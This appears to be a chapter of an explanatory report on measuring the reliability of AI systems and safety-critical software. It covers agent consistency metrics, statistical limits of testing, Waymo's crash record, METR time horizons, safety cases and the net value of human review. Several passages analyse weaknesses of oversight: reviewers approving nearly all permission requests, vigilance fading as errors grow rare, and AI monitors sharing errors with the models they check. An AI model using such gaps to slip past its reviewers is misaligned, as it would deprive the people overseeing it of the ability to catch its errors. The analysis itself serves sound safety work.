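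If an agent succeeds on each run with probability 0.9, independently of the other runs, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all eight succeed, each run would have to succeed 98.7 percent of the time. Researchers write pass^8 for the chance that all eight runs succeed and pass@8 for the chance that at least one does. For this agent, pass@8 is almost exactly 100 percent, so a developer who reported only that figure could make the agent look flawless.

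Real runs may not be independent. A second agent might always succeed at nine tasks in ten and always fail at the tenth. Its average success rate is also 90 percent, but so is its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a randomly chosen task. This agent is much easier to manage, because its user can find the tasks it fails at and give them to someone else.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference, among others. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. They used twelve metrics to cover four dimensions of reliability.

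| Dimension | What they measured | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Success, actions taken and resources used over repeated runs | Success varied between runs in all models; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Success after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions, relative to normal conditions | Most models coped with faults and formats; rewording hurt some much more than others |
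| Predictability | Agents' confidence in their work compared with the results | Calibration improved; the ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how severely | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Overall, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

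The measure of consistent success is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. The first 90 percent agent would score 0.64 with enough runs, and the second would score 1. But an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from capability. Under the engineering definition, by contrast, that agent would be completely unreliable. A requirement for an agent must therefore set both a minimum success rate and a minimum consistency. With only five runs, the measure also slightly overstates consistency, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

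Rabanser and colleagues are right to leave safety out of their overall score. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1 percent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4 percent. They recommend treating safety as a separate limit that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

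The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy calls for some caution. Most models already scored near the maximum for handling faults and changed formats, so the overall score had less room to rise. This cannot explain why success was so inconsistent, since consistency scores had plenty of room to improve. The tests used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so later ones may do better.

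Errors in the answer key also affected the results. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. With the faulty tasks included, agents looked worse calibrated, partly because a confident, correct agent is scored as overconfident when the key is wrong.

They conclude that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable without that review. Like the EU expert group's rule that less oversight calls for more testing, this conclusion is weak where it assumes that human review is effective. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all permission requests, so a developer who accepts lower reliability because a person reviews the output should first check how well that person reviews it.

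### Who sets the threshold

In Europe, the provider will largely set the reliability threshold. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard meant to support the Act's risk management duties, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. A single figure for triage tools, hiring software and border checks would make little sense, so the drafters had little choice. But a stricter threshold means more testing and delay for the provider, while patients bear the risk if the threshold is too loose.

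The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Suppose nurses working alone miss 4 percent of urgent patients, the hospital's old scoring chart misses 3 percent and the new tool misses 2.5 percent. The tool beats both, but fails the limit of 2 percent in the requirement above. TR 5469 names four established principles for accepting risk, and three of them correspond roughly to these baselines:

- Positive risk balance compares the system with people and asks whether it does less harm overall.
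- GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", compares it with the system it replaces.
- Minimum endogenous mortality sets an absolute limit. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and lets a new technology add only a small fraction to it.

The fourth, ALARP, has no fixed baseline. It requires developers to keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

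Human performance seems the natural baseline for a tool that takes over human work, but it is hard to define because nurses differ and the same nurse may do worse at four in the morning. A nurse and a tool with the same error rate can also cause different amounts of harm, because a nurse's bad habit endangers her own patients, whereas a software fault recurs in every hospital that installs it. If a nurse will still check the labels, the hospital should compare the nurse using the tool with the nurse alone, because the two together can do worse than the better of them would alone.

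Data on the previous system are usually easier to get, but if that system performed poorly, the standard is low. Unless the requirement covers subgroups separately, a new tool can also meet an "overall" standard by doing better for most patients while doing worse for those who need an interpreter.

An absolute limit avoids both problems. Rabanser and colleagues cite an example from aviation, the US regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In an overcrowded emergency department, however, a strict limit could keep out a tool that misses fewer patients than the staff do now. Kindermann thinks that engineers who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that one day they may have to explain why they left out AI that would have prevented an accident.

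A hospital can write a stricter threshold than the manufacturer's into the purchase contract. To choose that threshold sensibly, it first has to find out how many urgent patients its own nurses miss.

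## How reliability is tested and how much testing can prove

To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester has to try it far more than 10,000 times. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses on average still has a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 uses without a failure (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so a clean record of that length could easily be luck.

### The rule of three

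Suppose a system with an unknown failure probability p passes n independent trials in a row, which has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, the tester can rule out every value of p that would make this record less than 5 percent likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

To support a claim that p is below some limit, the tester needs enough failure-free trials to equal about 3 divided by that limit. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

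| Claim | Clean trials needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| The triage tool misses at most 2 percent of urgent patients | 150 urgent patients | 15 days, at 10 urgent patients a day |
| A system fails at most once in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses | 150 days, at 200 uses a day |
| A system fails at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years with one copy, 34 years with 10,000 copies |

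If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000. For 99 percent confidence with no failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

A short test also rejects many good systems. A triage tool that misses 1 percent of urgent patients, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of getting 150 of them right in a row. The hospital could instead test the tool on 1,000 urgent patients and allow up to 12 misses. A tool that misses 2 percent would still pass less than one time in twenty, but the better tool would pass about four times in five. This test would take 100 days at a hospital that sees 10 urgent patients a day.

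The formula holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, the system stays the same throughout, and somebody recognises every failure. Testing a system on 30,000 records from one quiet hospital shows little about how it would perform in a busy one. If the 30,000 records are all copies of the same record, the tests after the first add nothing.

### Why very high reliability cannot be shown by testing

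*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, applies this kind of reasoning to software for aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill. Its example is a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. If testers ran 10,000 copies day and night, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

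Butler and Finelli then examined ways to shorten the test. One possibility was to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, then extend the line. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate dropped from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent as programmers removed its first six faults. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. But rarer faults take longer to appear, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

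Testing faster than real time helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only 1.3 years. Flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so this approach saves little time. The tester also has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. A computer could run the triage tool on a year of old records overnight, but two senior doctors would need months to judge its answers.

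Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. But versions written by different programmers can fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot confirm independence at the very low failure rates required, because that would take as much testing as confirming the original reliability claim.

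Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most demanding requirements often exceed what anyone can demonstrate. In a Bayesian calculation, if testers start with no useful knowledge of a system's failure rate (a flat prior) and then watch it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is only one half. A million hours without failure is therefore weak evidence that a system will run for a billion.

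According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Such systems may be much more reliable than a test can prove. Most requirements for today's AI systems can still be tested, because the error rates they permit are usually measured in percent. A test can readily check whether the triage tool meets its 2 percent limit, but it cannot prove that the tool will almost never make a particular catastrophic mistake.

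### How many miles a self-driving car needs

Road deaths are rare per mile, so they pose the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for American drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a car does no worse takes 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

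Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent takes far longer, because the statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. The estimate requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. Injuries require less driving to test because they are more common. At the American rate of 77 per 100 million miles, under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

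In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list objected that the test fleet could be larger than 100 cars. If 100,000 cars were each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is right, but a fleet that size would already be carrying the public, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to allow it.

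### What Waymo's crash record shows

That is roughly what has happened with robotaxis. By June 2026, Waymo, the largest American operator to publish its mileage, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside the car.

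| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An airbag inflating in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on those counts. They are slightly too narrow because the calculation treats the human figures as exact.

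The human figures involve some judgement. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

The rule of three also helps interpret the results for individual cities. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100 percent reduction in both. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, so its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 67.1 ≈ 0.04 crashes per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, which gives a limit of 0.35. The human rate there is 0.22, so Waymo could still be worse than human drivers at avoiding serious-injury crashes.

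Waymo produced these results itself, though it publishes the data and has put the methods through peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, read the crash reports, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo found.

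The IIHS figures vary by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin. The Austin result means very little because it covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would have had only two or three crashes over that distance at the study's average rate. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. This doesn't contradict the IIHS figure, because the two studies count different crashes over different years, but Waymo's advantage there seems to be smaller for minor crashes.

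Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people per mile than ordinary drivers do on the same cities' streets. They do not show whether it also causes fewer deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths and does not report them separately from serious injuries. Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. With one death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. The human death rate they use also covers freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

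Fewer serious injuries suggest fewer deaths, since both depend heavily on impact speed. But a fault that appears once in a billion miles and kills several people would not affect the injury figures until it happened.

Other gaps limit how widely the results apply. The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, which is the right comparison for the effect on today's traffic but a low standard for a machine. Waymo cites insurance data from a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent car models. That addresses the objection that Waymo's cars are only safer than old cars, but not the objection that the benchmark includes bad drivers. None of the cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. The cars can also get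 help from remote staff, so the crash rate reflects the performance of both.

Waymo's record is also not evidence of how safe its competitors are. Companies must report their crashes to the US government but not their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies with that of human drivers. But if a company's cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers in every category, the mix would be the same, so this method cannot show whether the cars are safe.

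### How the success bar changes the result

AI agents fail often enough for testers to measure their reliability, but the result depends heavily on the success rate the testers require. METR, a research organisation, rates agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent.

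The two figures come from one curve of success against task length. Between them, making the task about 11 times shorter raises the success rate from 50 to 80 percent. If the curve kept that shape, 99 percent success would require tasks of about seven seconds. That figure is only an extrapolation, because the curve is based mostly on tasks where success was much less certain. Still, it shows why a 50 percent horizon of almost five hours does not justify delegating five hours of work unsupervised. Confirming 99 percent success on a particular kind of task would take about 300 consecutive runs without a failure.

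The horizon also depends on the tasks. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a revised set of tasks, on which the same model's 50 percent horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes. Two months later METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent AI models by up to 20 percent. It has since estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

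The 80 percent horizon was also doubling every 4.2 months, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At that pace, it would take over 14 months to grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes. An employer who needs four successes in five would therefore have to wait over a year longer than expected from the headline figure, and one who needs 99 in 100 would have to wait even longer.

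### What each kind of test can miss

Developers usually begin with a held-out test, which uses examples they kept out of training. The test measures performance on familiar kinds of cases, takes few resources and is easy to repeat. Its results can be misleading if the examples leak into the training data or differ from the cases the system will meet, or if the answer key is wrong.

OpenAI found two of these faults when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems that was widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a real software project, and automated tests check whether the model has solved it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4 percent of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen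 some of the benchmark's problems during training.

The 59.4 percent means that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent, were faulty. It does not apply to the whole benchmark, because those 138 problems were not a random sample. A test that accepts only the original programmers' bug fix penalises a model that finds another fix and rewards one that remembers the original, so near the top of the scale a higher score may reflect memory more than ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

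Stress and shift tests deliberately change the inputs. For the triage tool, testers could remove a blood pressure reading, use another hospital's abbreviations or simulate the patient numbers of a flu epidemic. These tests show how performance declines outside the usual conditions, but only for changes that somebody thought of, which in 2019 would not have included the symptoms of Covid-19.

Adversarial testers search for inputs that make a system fail, as an attacker would. One success proves that a weakness exists, but it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because the testers chose the inputs for their difficulty. If they find nothing, the system may be sound, or they may have lacked time or imagination. The rule of three does not apply here either, because their attempts are not a sample of ordinary use.

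Simulation can produce dangerous situations that would take years to meet on the road. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes of everyday traffic. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. But the simulator gave the software the exact position of every other vehicle, so the test could not reveal errors in recognising them. It would also have missed the main fault at Tempe, where the software kept changing its classification of what it had detected. To address the lack of data on deaths, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had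 to respond. These results are encouraging, but they cover only crashes that humans cause, and software may have fatal crashes of a kind that people do not.

In a silent trial, a system processes real cases alongside current practice, but nobody acts on its output. The hospital could run the triage tool for three months without showing nurses the labels, then compare those labels with the doctors' later judgements. This would test the tool on real patients, including those with missing data, without a wrong label harming anyone. But a silent trial cannot show how nurses would respond to the labels. They might ignore correct labels or follow wrong ones, as the professionals and radiologists did in the experiments on advice.

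Staged release includes these reactions in the test while limiting the harm. The hospital might begin with one ward or one shift, and expand if all goes well. The danger is expanding on too little evidence. If an emergency department sees 6,000 patients in a month without a failure, the rule of three excludes only failures more frequent than one in 2,000. If ten hospitals of that size were using the tool three months later, a failure affecting one patient in 4,000 would occur about once every two days. Early sites may also have unusually keen staff, and a slow effect such as fading skill would not appear in a month.

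Monitoring after release is the only method that covers actual use at full scale and the only one that can catch very rare failures. But people have to be harmed first, and somebody has to notice. For example, a patient whom the tool wrongly classified as able to wait may go home and later visit another hospital, which has no reason to inform the first.

Good monitoring also requires a record of how often people used the system and comparable definitions of failure. IIHS had to discard hundreds of duplicate reports from the American crash database and judge the severity of the rest from written descriptions. It estimated that only 22 percent of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough for a driver to report to the police. Its researchers consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow and want the government to collect better data.

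### Safety cases

Since each method leaves gaps, developers of critical systems combine the evidence from these methods in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It links every claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that the claim must be explicit because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

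For the triage tool, the main claim might be that the hospital can use it for adults without unacceptable risk. Part of the argument would look like this.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses at most 2 percent of urgent patients | Test on 1,000 urgent patients | Future patients resemble those in the test |
| It gives no label when a measurement is missing | Review of the code, and tests that remove each measurement | The department's devices mark missing readings correctly |
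| Nurses catch most of the patients it misses | Trial in which nurses see the labels | Nurses have as much time in daily work as in the trial |

The layout makes weak points easier to find. A critic who knows the department is short of staff at night can directly challenge the last assumption. The argument can also include evidence that a statistical test can't supply, such as a proof that a conventional safety device cuts the power whatever the AI does.

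Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release a new configuration. The safety case lists possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses whether the evidence meets them. The crash record after release is a check on that process. Waymo says that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a car "safe enough".

A safety case still depends on judgement, and doubt about the argument limits what it can prove. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of such cases because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose experts are 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1 percent is the chance that the system always fails, which makes the chance of failure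 on the next use about 1 in 100. This is very pessimistic, but it shows that a strong claim gives little assurance without equally strong confidence in the reasoning. The developer usually writes the case and wants it to succeed, so someone independent should look for errors in it.

An update can invalidate the evidence that a system is reliable, because that evidence applies only to the version the developers tested. Suppose a system passes 29,000 trials, fails one, and its programmers correct the fault. The corrected program is probably better, but it has no test record of its own. With conventional software, programmers can often show that a small correction doesn't affect the rest of the program, but retraining a neural network can change its answer to any input, including inputs it used to get right.

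Developers can reuse some of their earlier work after an update. The list of hazards may still be valid, and they can run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine those where the answers differ. If 20 answers in 30,000 have changed, doctors can review those 20 in an afternoon. The comparison doesn't cover cases outside the set, and if the developers use the same set for every update, they will gradually tune the system to that set.

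Waymo's 271.3 million miles also span many software releases. Waymo combines them because dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a statistical test, and it notes that studies of older safety technology did the same. Applying the combined record to the next release therefore assumes that Waymo's process will keep producing software at least as good.

A hospital that rents its triage tool as an online service may have even less evidence that the tool is reliable, because the provider can replace the model without telling anyone. The contract should therefore require notice of every update and let the hospital keep the old version until it has repeated its tests. If an urgent security fix leaves no time for this, the nurses would have to assess patients without the tool.

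## How much safety a human reviewer adds

The triage tool's safety case relied on nurses to catch most of the patients the tool misses. But nurses can also change labels that were right, so a high catch rate does not prove that their review makes patients safer. The net effect depends on three rates:

- e, the system's error rate
- d, the reviewer's hit rate, here the share of wrong outputs that she corrects
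- f, her false-override rate, the share of correct outputs that she replaces with wrong ones

After review,

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The first term covers the errors she leaves, and the second covers the errors she adds.

In an invented case, a program decides 100,000 applications for aid and officials review every one, with e = 2 percent, d = 60 percent and f = 3 percent. The program makes 2,000 errors. The officials correct 1,200 of them and leave 800, but they also wrongly change 3 percent of the 98,000 correct decisions, which adds 2,940 errors. The review therefore raises the total from 2,000 errors to 3,740, even though the officials corrected most of the program's errors and left 97 percent of its correct decisions alone.

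Review breaks even when the officials correct as many errors as they add:

ed = (1 − e)f, so f = ed ÷ (1 − e) = 0.012 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.2 percent.

If the program erred in only 0.2 percent of cases, the break-even rate would be 0.12 percent, or about one wrong override for every 830 correct decisions. As a program becomes more accurate, its reviewer must wrongly override it less often for the review to reduce errors overall.

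The result can change if the two kinds of error do unequal harm. The program's errors might mostly leave eligible families without money, while the officials' wrong overrides mostly pay a family slightly too much. Review then reduces the total harm if an uncorrected error is more than 2,940 ÷ 1,200 = 2.45 times as bad as a wrong override. If it is ten times as bad, the harm is 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 units without review and 800 × 10 + 2,940 = 10,940 with it, and the break-even f rises to about 12 percent. These calculations leave out the officials' wages and the delay, and someone has to choose the ratio of ten.

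### Why the hit rate changes with the system

The formula treats d as fixed, but d depends partly on how good the system is. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why in the case of process plants, where machines handle normal running and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must then step in after long periods without practice, when the plant is behaving unusually and running it takes more skill than normal. She also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.

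Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is odd to expect the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

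Her paper doesn't estimate how far a hit rate falls, but experiments on visual search give some idea. Participants look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and researchers vary how often one is present. In one artificial baggage task, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the share of targets that participants missed.

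*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present (g = −1.80, 95 percent interval −2.14 to −1.46), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not clearly change. This shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices. The average shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies found larger effects. Few of the experiments had targets in under 1 percent of trials, so applying the result to a system that errs once in 10,000 cases is an extrapolation.

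If reviewers of AI behave the same way, d and f both fall as errors become rarer. The officials in the invented case have a d′ of about 2.1. If they had the same ability but were more reluctant to override, they might have a hit rate of 33 percent and a false-override rate of 0.5 percent.

| Review | Errors left | Errors added | Total | Harm if an error left counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
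| None | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| d = 60%, f = 3% | 800 | 2,940 | 3,740 | 10,940 |
| d = 33%, f = 0.5% | 1,340 | 490 | 1,830 | 13,890 |

The reluctant officials make the fewest errors in total, but they do more harm when missed errors are the serious ones. Reluctance therefore makes sense for a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible, and an employer who judges her only on accuracy will encourage it.

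The known remedies for missing rare targets are weak. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find more of them. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that gave feedback after every trial, perhaps because people kept learning that there had been nothing to find. Such feedback can therefore make things worse, which complicates the advice to tell overseers how their decisions turned out.

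Reviewers may also check less on purpose. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to check each draft from an AI system. An error takes κ minutes on average to find and R minutes to repair, or c minutes to deal with later if she misses it. If she knows the system's error rate and wants to minimise the total time, the share of drafts that go out with an error is

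κ ÷ (c − R),

as long as the system itself errs more often than that. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the share is 0.85 percent. When the system errs in 10 percent of drafts, she checks each for about 12 minutes and finds 92 percent of the errors. When it errs in 2 percent, she checks for about 4 minutes and finds 58 percent. The better system saves her time, but the same number of errors get through.

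The exact balance depends on how quickly Lijo assumes checking finds errors. Lijo also assumes that the worker never wrongly overrides the system and knows its error rate. In a small experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting system erred one-tenth as often as it did. The reviewer then checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

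Some evidence suggests that people have the same tendency. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse one stayed more alert. An employer can pay people to stay vigilant, but the pay required rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to research by Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

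### When the person and the system fail together

A hospital can also overestimate d by measuring it on all patients rather than only those the AI misdiagnoses. Doctors may do worse on those patients if the same cases are hard for both them and the AI. The rate at which both fail equals the doctors' overall failure rate times the system's only if the failures are independent.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give an invented example of 1,000 cases that clinicians and a language model diagnose separately.

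| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 84.5% | 8.0% |
| Model wrong | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71 percent, of cases. Both are actually wrong in 1.5 percent, about twice as many. The clinicians are right in 90.5 percent of all cases but in only 6.0 ÷ 7.5 = 80 percent of those the model gets wrong. A hospital that used 90.5 percent for d in the formula would therefore expect about half as many shared errors as it gets.

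Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to draw up such a table from their own cases before they adopt a model. They suggest, for example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. The idea is sound but needs a lot of data. By their calculation, a reviewer and model whose errors were independent would pass this test in only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 percent of audits with 20,000. Most hospitals will have to assume some dependence because they cannot rule it out.

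There are several reasons to expect human and AI errors to overlap. Some cases are hard for both, and Amoei and colleagues cite a study in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. Training may increase the overlap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if developers train a system on human judgements of its work, the remaining errors will resemble those people miss. The review itself can also stop the two judgements from being independent. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of the sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, against 3 percent when it answered first.

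A second AI system is probably a less independent check than a person. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four AI models recognised synthetic images in legal evidence. Across 999 images, the models' successes correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, and with people's at 0.26 to 0.34. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more mistakes. Replacing human reviewers with another model may therefore make the check less independent, even if the model is more accurate.

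Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. If each of three reviewers has an independent 40 percent chance of noticing an error, a majority will notice it only 35 percent of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) observed this effect in one experiment, where larger groups missed more targets when targets made up 10 percent of the items. If an office instead acted on any single objection, the three reviewers would catch 78 percent of errors. But if each wrongly objects to 3 percent of correct outputs, together they would object to almost 9 percent.

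Engineers who estimate human error have formulas for dependence between successive checks, which is how much a failure in one check raises the chance of failure in the next. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reproduces a set of these formulas. Under high dependence, a checker who would fail with probability p alone fails with probability (1 + p) ÷ 2 if the previous check failed. If two checkers each fail 10% of the time alone, both fail in 1% of cases when they are independent, but in 5.5% when dependence is high.

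### How much credit engineers give an operator

Safety engineers limit how much they count on a person's response to reduce a plant's risk. The UK's safety regulator, HSE, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. If the plant takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, HSE might accept a failure rate of one in 100, but no lower.

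IEC 61511, which applies the principles of IEC 61508 to the process industries, sets the same limit of 10. Under IEC's guidance (2003), a company may claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces a risk by a factor of up to 10 without designing the alarm as a safety system, but it must describe the response in writing, train the operator and show that she has enough time to respond. If it claims more than 10, the whole system must meet the standard, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment she uses. That edition has since been replaced, but HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, keeps the limit.

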